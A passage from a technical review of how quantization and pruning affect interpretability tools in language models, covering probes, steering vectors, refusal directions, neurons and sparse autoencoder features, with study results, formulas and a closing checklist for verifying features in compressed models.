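If the shift has a component along the probe's weights, every score changes by about the same amount. A researcher can correct this without labels by running ordinary text through both models and subtracting the difference in average score from the bias b. Duan used a broader label-free correction that realigns the activations, and it repaired all 111 failing cases in a separate set of tests.

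The formula also fits another result from Izawa and colleagues. They trained an adapter that let models report their own bit-width with perfect accuracy when GPTQ had rounded the weights in groups of 128. The adapter failed on models rounded with AWQ, and even on GPTQ models with a different group size. Each of these rounding setups produces a different E and therefore a different shift.

### Steering vectors extracted again

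Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, studied steering in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. At each precision, they extracted a new difference-of-means vector from a layer halfway through the model, using the same pairs of contrasting texts. They left for later work whether a vector extracted at one precision also works at another.

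The INT8 vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit ones, or angles of about 4 to 9 degrees. For NF4, the similarity was 0.945 to 0.990, or about 8 to 19 degrees. Under NF4, Llama's vectors changed most and Gemma's least. An outlier that is the same in both sets of texts would inflate the similarity between raw activations, but it can't inflate these similarities because it cancels in the difference of means.

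At the largest of these angles, a transferred vector of length 10 would move activations about 9.5 along the newly extracted direction and 3.3 perpendicular to it. The vector would probably still steer the model, but the perpendicular component could have side effects.

A vector can point the right way and still damage the model more after quantization. To test this, Bhandari and Wade compared the damage at equal effect. They chose a target effect from the 16-bit model's results, usually half of the largest effect they had observed, and found the strength α* at which each version reached it. The cost of steering is then

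cost = accuracy without steering − accuracy at α*

measured on 200 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Comparing the versions at the same strength would have mixed up cost and effect, since quantized models needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the 16-bit strength.

The sentiment test covered every model except Gemma, which needed much larger steering strengths. The table shows how much more performance the quantized model lost from steering than the 16-bit one did, in percentage points, with 90% confidence intervals.

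| Model | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to 1.6) | 1.4 (−1.6 to 4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 (−3.9 to 6.3) | 1.2 (−5.5 to 7.9) |
| Mistral-7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to 2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| All three | −1.0 (−2.6 to 0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to 3.3) |

Both combined intervals include zero, so neither shows a difference. This doesn't mean there is none, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate and then check that the whole interval lies within that margin.

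Bhandari and Wade set the margin at 3 points. The combined INT8 interval falls within it, but the NF4 interval extends to 3.3. They call the NF4 result inconclusive because the data are compatible with both no extra loss and slightly more than the tolerable amount. They treat the INT8 result as provisional because they have finished only three of the twelve planned combinations of model and behavior.

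Mistral's result is odd because steering seems to reduce its accuracy less after quantization. NF4 lowered its accuracy from 54.4% to 35.1% before any steering. In a second set of runs, its accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, while the other three models lost 2 to 5 points. Bhandari and Wade suggest that a model with lower accuracy has less accuracy left to lose. This can't fully explain the result, because steering lowered the 16-bit models' accuracy by only 2 to 5 points on average, so a difference of −8 implies that it slightly improved the NF4 copy.

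They also steered all four models toward longer or shorter reasoning. Reasoning grew gradually longer as steering strength increased, until the models ran on without stopping. It could be shortened by only 12 to 30% before the models produced nothing. Quantization barely changed this pattern or the strengths at which the models broke down, which varied far more between models. Steering was reliable only between −4 and 4 in Mistral but between −200 and 200 in Gemma, partly because Gemma's activation vectors at the steered layer are about 40 times as long.

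### The refusal direction under quantization and pruning

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared quantization with pruning, which sets some weights to zero, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They extracted a new refusal vector from each compressed model instead of reusing the one from the original model. To do this, they computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at every layer and at several token positions near the end of the prompt, then selected the candidate most closely tied to refusal.

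| Compression | Layer and token position of the selected direction | Cosine similarity with the original |
|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | Unchanged in both models | 0.990 to 0.996 |
| AWQ | Unchanged in both models | 0.994 to 0.996 |
| Pruning | Changed in four of five pruned models | 0.34 to 0.90 |

The pruned model whose direction stayed at the same place in the network also had the highest similarity of the five, 0.90. This suggests that some of the low values come from comparing directions at different places. A change of place doesn't necessarily mean that the underlying representation moved much. The selection keeps only the best candidate, so if two were nearly tied, a small disturbance could change which one is selected.

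Quantization hardly moved the direction by either measure. But Chhabra and Khalili report a 50% compression rate for every method, which would mean 8 bits for quantization, so the result may not extend to 4-bit weights.

### Transferring a steering vector

*One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) compared transferred steering tools with newly fitted ones. The experiments reduced toxic language in two base models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, and fitted each tool on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. Makarov tested both the ordinary difference of means and clustered maps, which sort the activations into clusters and give each token its own mixture of the shifts between toxic and non-toxic clusters.

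Makarov left out the first token when fitting because its vector in the middle of Granite typically has length 4,146, compared with 14.4 for other tokens.

NF4 moved the average activation by 7 to 11% of its length, close to the 10% in the earlier example, and INT8 moved it by 2 to 3%. The difference-of-means vector kept a cosine similarity of 0.993 to 0.996 under NF4 and at least 0.9998 under INT8. These vectors were more stable than those of Bhandari and Wade, but the models, behavior and texts all differ, so it isn't clear why.

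A vector also changes when researchers fit it on different texts, which gives a sense of how large these shifts are. Refitting on random 80% subsets of the data at full precision moved the clustered maps' average shift, which closely follows the ordinary vector, by a half to a quarter as much as NF4 did. But an 80% subset shares most of its texts with the full set. For an average over N texts with variance v, the two comparisons have variances of

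- 80% subset against full set: (1/0.8 − 1) v/N = 0.25 v/N
- two independent sets: 2 v/N

Independent sets therefore differ by √8 ≈ 2.8 times as much as a subset and the full set do. Rounding the weights to 4 bits with NF4 shifted the steering direction about as much as collecting entirely new comments would (0.7 to 1.5 times as much).

Steering still worked on the quantized models: at the highest strength, the best clustered map removed 88 to 92% of their toxicity, whether Makarov had transferred or refitted it. For NF4, Makarov compared transferred and refitted versions of four tools, at three strengths in two models. For the ordinary vector and two clustered maps, the difference in toxicity was never statistically significant. The refitted version of the fourth tool left more toxicity in four of six comparisons, but this may be due to chance, because Makarov refitted it only once and it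 also changes considerably when refitted at full precision.

Makarov notes that these results found no evidence of a difference but didn't test for equivalence. The confidence intervals limit the toxicity added by transfer to at most 14% of what remains with the ordinary vector. In Granite at the highest strength, the average toxicity score is 0.050 with that vector and 0.213 without steering, so transfer would add at most 0.007. An increase that small may be acceptable in practice, but it wouldn't clearly satisfy the 10% margin that Makarov set for a different comparison.

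NF4 also raised toxicity without steering, by 12% in Granite and 8% in Gemma, although the increase in Gemma was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. A steering vector that transfers perfectly can therefore still leave a quantized model more toxic than the original.

### What happens to individual neurons

Some tools read single MLP neurons instead of directions in the residual stream. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) examined neurons in the first, middle and last layers of six models under INT8 and NF4 quantization.

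They first counted dead neurons, whose activations stay at or near zero on every text. Quantization could create more by erasing small differences between weights, but the share of dead neurons barely changed. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. In Phi-2 the figures were 21.51% and 21.46%, and the other models had almost none.

They also counted salient neurons, those that contribute most to a model's answers on a reading-comprehension test.

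| Model | 16-bit | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |

The count rose in the two smallest models and fell in Mistral and the larger Qwen. Singh and Sajjad suggest that rounding noise forces small models to spread computation over more neurons, but five models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences. Some individual layers changed more than the totals. In Mistral's first layer, for example, the count fell from 513 to 142 under NF4.

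Their measure of redundancy, the number of neuron pairs with a correlation above 0.8, also gave mixed results. Phi-2 had fewer such pairs after quantization than at full precision, while the number in Llama-2-7B changed little.

Llama-2-7B has almost the same number of salient neurons at 16 bits (1,280) as under INT8 (1,279), but the two sets could overlap almost completely or only in part. To check whether a tool that relies on particular neurons still works after quantization, researchers need to compare those neurons on the same texts in both versions of the model.

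## Do sparse autoencoders still work on quantized models?

An SAE is harder to reuse on a quantized model than a probe is, because an SAE uses thousands of directions, many of them weak, while a probe uses one. The SAE's labels are also useful only if each dictionary entry still responds to the same text.

Two studies from mid-2026 reached seemingly conflicting results on whether SAEs carry over to quantized models, but they used rounding methods of very different quality, and only one tracked individual features. That study found that just 12.4% of the features in Gemma-2-2B survived 4-bit rounding. In the other, SAEs for two Gemma 3 models reconstructed the activations of 4-bit copies almost as well as those of the originals.

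### Tracking features one by one

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, a separate paper from the one on probes, kept each SAE fixed and rounded only the model's weights. Duan ran the same Wikipedia text through the original and the rounded model and encoded both sets of activations with the same SAE. Each dictionary entry then has two activations per token, xₜ from the original model and yₜ from the rounded one. The Pearson correlation measures how well they agree:

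c = sum of (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √(sum of (xₜ − x̄)² · sum of (yₜ − ȳ)²)

A feature survives if c is above 0.9, is degraded if c is between 0.5 and 0.9, and is damaged if c is below 0.5. Duan counted only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model, which left 5,688 of 32,768 for Pythia-70M and 7,144 of 16,384 for Gemma-2-2B.

The rounding was the plainest kind, with one scale per output channel of each weight matrix and no correction for errors.

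| Bits | Pythia: survived (%) | Gemma: survived (%) | Gemma: damaged (%) | Gemma: mean correlation | Gemma: change in perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 0 | 0.966 | +2.6 |
| 7 | 86.3 | 81.3 | 0 | 0.943 | −5.6 |
| 6 | 62.4 | 51.3 | 0 | 0.891 | +4.0 |
| 5 | 38.0 | 27.7 | 5.9 | 0.764 | +17.7 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 12.4 | 54.7 | 0.494 | +46.1 |

Strong features survive best. At 6 bits, only 5% of Gemma's features survived in the quarter with the lowest peak activations, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. A simple noise model predicts this. If rounding adds independent noise with variance n² to a feature whose own variance is σ², then

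c = 1 / √(1 + n²/σ²)

This falls to 0.9 when the noise variance reaches 23% of the feature's variance. For a feature with a standard deviation of 10, that happens when the noise has a standard deviation of about 4.8. For a feature with a standard deviation of 1, it happens at about 0.48.

High peaks can also make a feature seem better preserved than it is, because large values dominate a correlation. Suppose a feature has the value 100 on one token, 1 on a hundred others and zero everywhere else. If rounding set the hundred smaller activations to zero, c would still be about 0.995.

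Duan also fitted a logistic regression that predicts survival at 6 bits from four statistics of the original model. Its AUC is 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. Rarity has the largest weight, with rarer features more likely to survive. But the regression also includes each feature's average activation over all tokens, and if two features have the same average, the rarer one must be stronger on average when it is active. The advantage of rare features may therefore be another effect of strength.

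Feature survival also depends on depth. At 5 bits, 94.7% of features survived in Pythia's layer 2 but only 38.0% in layer 4, where errors from more layers have accumulated. Both figures come from the same rounded model, so no single measure of its output could predict both.

### How much depends on the 0.9 cut-off?

The 6-bit survival rate for Gemma depends heavily on Duan's choice of cut-off. The mean correlation was 0.891 and the median 0.903, so a typical feature is very close to the 0.900 cut-off. About 1.3% of features lie between 0.900 and 0.903. At that density, moving the cut-off by 0.01 would change the survival rate by about 5 percentage points.

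When Duan tried other correlation cut-offs for Pythia at 6 bits, 80.1% of features survived at 0.80, 73.1% at 0.85, 62.4% at 0.90 and 44.4% at 0.95. The same data can therefore fit both "half the features survive" and "nearly every feature is slightly degraded". The 4-bit result depends less on the cut-off, since more than half of Gemma's features had a correlation below 0.5.

Some of the blurring may come from how the SAE switches features on. The Gemma SAE uses a JumpReLU, which leaves inputs above a learned threshold unchanged and sets all others to zero. With a threshold of 5, lowering the input from 5.1 to 4.9 changes the output from 5.1 to 0.

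Duan's numbers fit this explanation. Removing a bit from the weights roughly doubles the size of their rounding error, which quadruples its variance. But the median correlations at 8, 7 and 6 bits imply that n²/σ² is about 6%, 11% and 23%, so it only about doubles with each bit removed. The number of threshold crossings would also double, because it grows in proportion to the size of the error, not its square. If the explanation is right, many of the degraded features still have nearly the same input and switch on or off when they are weak.

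### Did rounding to 7 bits really improve Gemma?

The paper claims that 7-bit rounding improved Gemma's perplexity while degrading 18.7% of its features. The improvement was between 6.3% and 6.7% on five random subsets of the text, so it isn't due to the choice of text. It was 6.5% when Duan gave the model more context for each prediction.

However, repeating the test on other text can't rule out that the rounding happened to improve the model by luck, because every repetition used the same rounded weights. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) contains code for a suitable control, though it uses the control for a different question. The control replaces the rounding error with random noise of the same average size. Running it with several random draws would show how often noise of that size improves the model by chance.

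A bigger problem is that the original model performed abnormally badly. Its perplexity was 458.5, or 46.4 with more context. Despite its title, the download page *Llamacpp Quantizations of Meta-Llama-3.1-8B* lists results for Gemma-2-2B, with a perplexity of 8.92 on text from the same collection. Disturbing a model that is working this badly could easily improve its predictions, perhaps by making it less confident in wrong answers.

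One possible cause is a missing start marker. Duan cut a continuous stream of text into blocks of 256 tokens and does not mention adding the marker to each block. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that removing the marker from Gemma 7B's input made a change to one word spread much more to other tokens. If the same happens in Gemma-2-2B, rounding errors may also have spread more than usual, and the survival rates could be too low.

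Perplexity measures only the model's predictions, so it could plausibly miss damage to features, but the 7-bit result isn't good evidence that it does.

### Why the reconstruction error stayed flat

The second study is a July 2026 LessWrong post, *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*. It applied Google DeepMind's published SAEs to Gemma 3 4B and 12B, using the INT8 and NF4 formats from bitsandbytes. Its main measure was the share of variance the SAE fails to explain:

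unexplained variance = squared reconstruction error / total variance of the activations

| Precision | Unexplained variance, 4B | Unexplained variance, 12B | Change in cross-entropy, 4B (%) | Change in cross-entropy, 12B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.0035 | 0.0042 | 0 | 0 |
| INT8 | 0.0038 | 0.0041 | +0.55 | −0.30 |
| NF4 | 0.0038 | 0.0044 | +1.99 | +2.69 |

Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity, so these percentages aren't comparable with the perplexity changes in Duan's table. Duan's 4-bit setting raised cross-entropy by 0.38, or 6.2%. If the Gemma 3 models started at about 2.5, which would be typical, NF4 raised theirs by only 0.05 to 0.07. The increase is also small for the 4-bit versions of Gemma-2-2B on its download page. Their perplexities are 9.23 and 9.31, an increase in cross-entropy of about 0.03 to 0.04, which is roughly a tenth of the increase from Duan's rounding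 on the same model.

Duan's 12.4% is therefore probably too pessimistic for the 4-bit models people use. NF4 gives each block of 64 weights its own scale, while Duan's method used one scale for each whole channel. At 8 bits, where rounding did little harm in either study, the results agree.

The two measures also respond to different kinds of damage. If outliers supply 99.6% of the variance, an SAE that reproduces only the outliers leaves 0.4% of the variance unexplained, about the same as the values in the table.

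Gemma 3 is probably a case of this kind. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports that the published SAE for Gemma 3 1B left just 1.1% of the variance unexplained while using about 11 features per token. The paper's own SAE, used on activations with every coordinate standardized, left 37% unexplained with 64 features per token. The two SAEs differ in other ways, but such a large gap suggests that a few coordinates dominate the raw variance.

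They also pruned the 1B model until it no longer worked. With half its weights removed, perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, yet the published SAE still left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained. So a low value doesn't even show that the model still functions, let alone that its features still mean the same thing. (The unpruned model's 64 is itself high. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, measured 10.8 for the same model.)

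The LessWrong post tests whether quantization changed the activations enough to matter. The change was 1.10 to 1.87 times the SAE's reconstruction error on the original model, which the author takes as evidence that the SAE still reconstructs activations well after a real disturbance. But the test doesn't show which directions changed. An SAE encodes whatever activation it receives, so it can reconstruct a shifted activation accurately by turning on different features. The author acknowledges that only comparing the features themselves could settle whether the SAE still identifies them correctly.

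### Evidence from pruned models

Pruning seems to harm many of the same features as quantization. Duan pruned both models until their perplexity roughly matched that of the 6-bit versions. Of the features that did not survive at least one of the two methods, 86% in Pythia and 79% in Gemma survived neither. If the failures were unrelated, the overlap would be about 24% and 37%. Weak features are presumably vulnerable to any disturbance. Results on pruning are therefore relevant to quantization, but they don't show how many features survive at a particular bit-width.

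Although their paper's title refers to compressed models, Gupte and colleagues tested only pruning and left quantization to future work. They removed half the weights of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B with Wanda, a method that deletes the least important weights, judged by their size and typical input. For Gemma, they then compared the original SAE with one they trained on the pruned model.

| Residual stream, layer 12 | Original SAE | Retrained SAE |
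|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| Change in the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation (KL divergence) | 0.114 | 0.219 |

The retrained SAE reconstructed activations slightly better, but its errors disturbed the model's predictions about twice as much. A smaller error can disturb predictions more if it lies along directions that later layers use.

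They also tested whether the SAE could be used to change one attribute without changing others, such as a city's country but not its language. The retrained SAE did better on all three attributes of cities, and the original did better on all three attributes of Nobel Prize winners. Retraining therefore had no clear advantage, though the original SAE may have benefited from a longer or better-tuned training run.

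Borobia and colleagues instead trained new SAEs on both the original and pruned models and matched features between the two dictionaries. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the other dictionary were each other's nearest neighbors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Gemma 3 1B with the smallest 30% of its weights removed, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. Rare features also survived more often in the other models.

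Part of this advantage may come from the SAEs' starting weights. SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds shared only 1.1 to 3.9% of their features by this measure. The comparisons between original and pruned models used seed 0 as their reference, and 50 to 80% of features matched at mild pruning levels. If the SAEs for the original and pruned models started from the same random weights, a rarely active feature would get few updates and could stay close to its starting direction in both. It would then count as a survivor even if neither SAE had learned much about it.

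Duan's method avoids this problem because it never retrains the SAE. Duan also found that frequently active features were more likely to fail, but excluded every feature active on 0.1% of tokens or fewer. There is still little reliable evidence about features that appear once in 10,000 tokens, which could include some that matter for safety.

### Do the changed features still have the same effects?

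A feature's activations can change without affecting its role in the model, so a complete test has to intervene on the feature itself. Duan ran no such tests. Borobia and colleagues compared the 100 features that matched best after pruning with the 100 that matched worst. They removed one feature at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the original Gemma 3 1B, the average change was 0.695 for the best-matching features and 0.696 for the worst. The other models gave similarly close results, and they conclude that how well a feature survives pruning doesn't predict its causal importance.

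The experiment probably couldn't have detected a difference. It encoded an activation with the SAE, set one feature to zero, decoded the result and compared the model's output with that of the untouched model. The SAE's reconstruction error would have changed the output even if no feature had been removed. That error is the same for both groups and may account for nearly all of the 0.695. The two groups could have quite different effects that are too small to detect next to this error.

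A cleaner intervention subtracts only the feature's own contribution:

h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ

where zᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ its direction in the dictionary. The reconstruction error then stays out of the comparison.

There is even less evidence on circuits, the networks of components that carry out a particular task. Researchers find them by altering components and measuring the effect on the output, which takes so many runs that low precision would save a lot of time. *PAHQ* (2025) argues that ordinary quantization doesn't preserve the mechanisms researchers are looking for and proposes adapting the precision during the search. The paper is about the compute needed to find circuits, and it doesn't establish whether a circuit found at full precision still operates in a quantized copy. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) calls the use of such tools on quantized models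 preliminary and the existing studies fragmented.

It also cites work in which quantization brought back knowledge that developers had trained a model to forget. Duan's check covers only features active in the original model, so it would miss a feature that quantization reactivates.

None of these SAE studies rounded activations to low precision throughout the model, although models that do this are already in use. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes versions for phones that Google trained to tolerate rounding to 2- and 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. That extra training could change features more than rounding alone, just as fine-tuning harmed probes more than quantization did.

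### When to reuse an SAE and when to retrain it

Reusing the original SAE is a sensible starting point for 8-bit weights and good 4-bit weight-only methods, because it requires no retraining and keeps the feature labels. If the quantized model has a fused rotation, the SAE's weights need converting first. Plain 4-bit rounding, 4-bit activations or further training will probably do more damage, so researchers should check any feature before relying on it.

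Retraining makes sense when important features fail the check but a newly trained probe can still find the information. Retraining takes computing time, and the new dictionary needs new labels. Because so few features match between dictionaries trained with different random seeds, most differences between the old and new dictionaries may be unrelated to quantization.

Such a comparison can be misleading because the result can depend on how the SAEs are trained. In *Does Quantization impact Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models?*, Masti, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained separate SAEs on 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The two models had almost the same accuracy on math problems, at 40.5% and 39.6%, yet 43% of SAE entries never activated for the 16-bit model and 65% for the 4-bit one. This gap is weak evidence that quantization removed many features, because it nearly disappeared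 with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations. With those, 0.4% of entries never activated for the 16-bit model and 0.5% for the 4-bit one.

Starting from the old SAE's weights should preserve more of the labels than starting from scratch. Another option is a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on matching activations from two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used one to compare models as different as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A crosscoder trained on a model and its quantized copy would give shared features a common label, though the paper doesn't test such a pair.

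A useful check of a compressed model concentrates on the features someone intends to use:

1. **Choose texts that contain the feature.** In 500,000 tokens of ordinary text, a feature that appears once in 100,000 tokens would be active only about five times. The sample should also include similar texts without the feature, to catch false alarms.
2. **Run the same tokens through both models.** Include the start marker if the SAE's training data had it, and confirm that the original model's perplexity is normal. Leave tokens with massive activations out of the calculations, but keep them in the input.
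3. **Compare each feature's activations.** Report the whole range of correlations instead of one survival rate. Correlation ignores scale, so c would still be 1 if quantization halved every activation. For a feature that triggers an alarm, also count how many verdicts change at the threshold in use.
4. **Compare the damage with a control.** Random weight noise of the same size shows whether the rounding error is unusually harmful. If the noise does as much damage, the size of the error is enough to explain the result.
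5. **Test the feature's effect.** Subtract zᵢdᵢ in each model and compare the output with that model's own output before the change. If a feature's activations match but its effect doesn't, it may still work for monitoring but not for steering.
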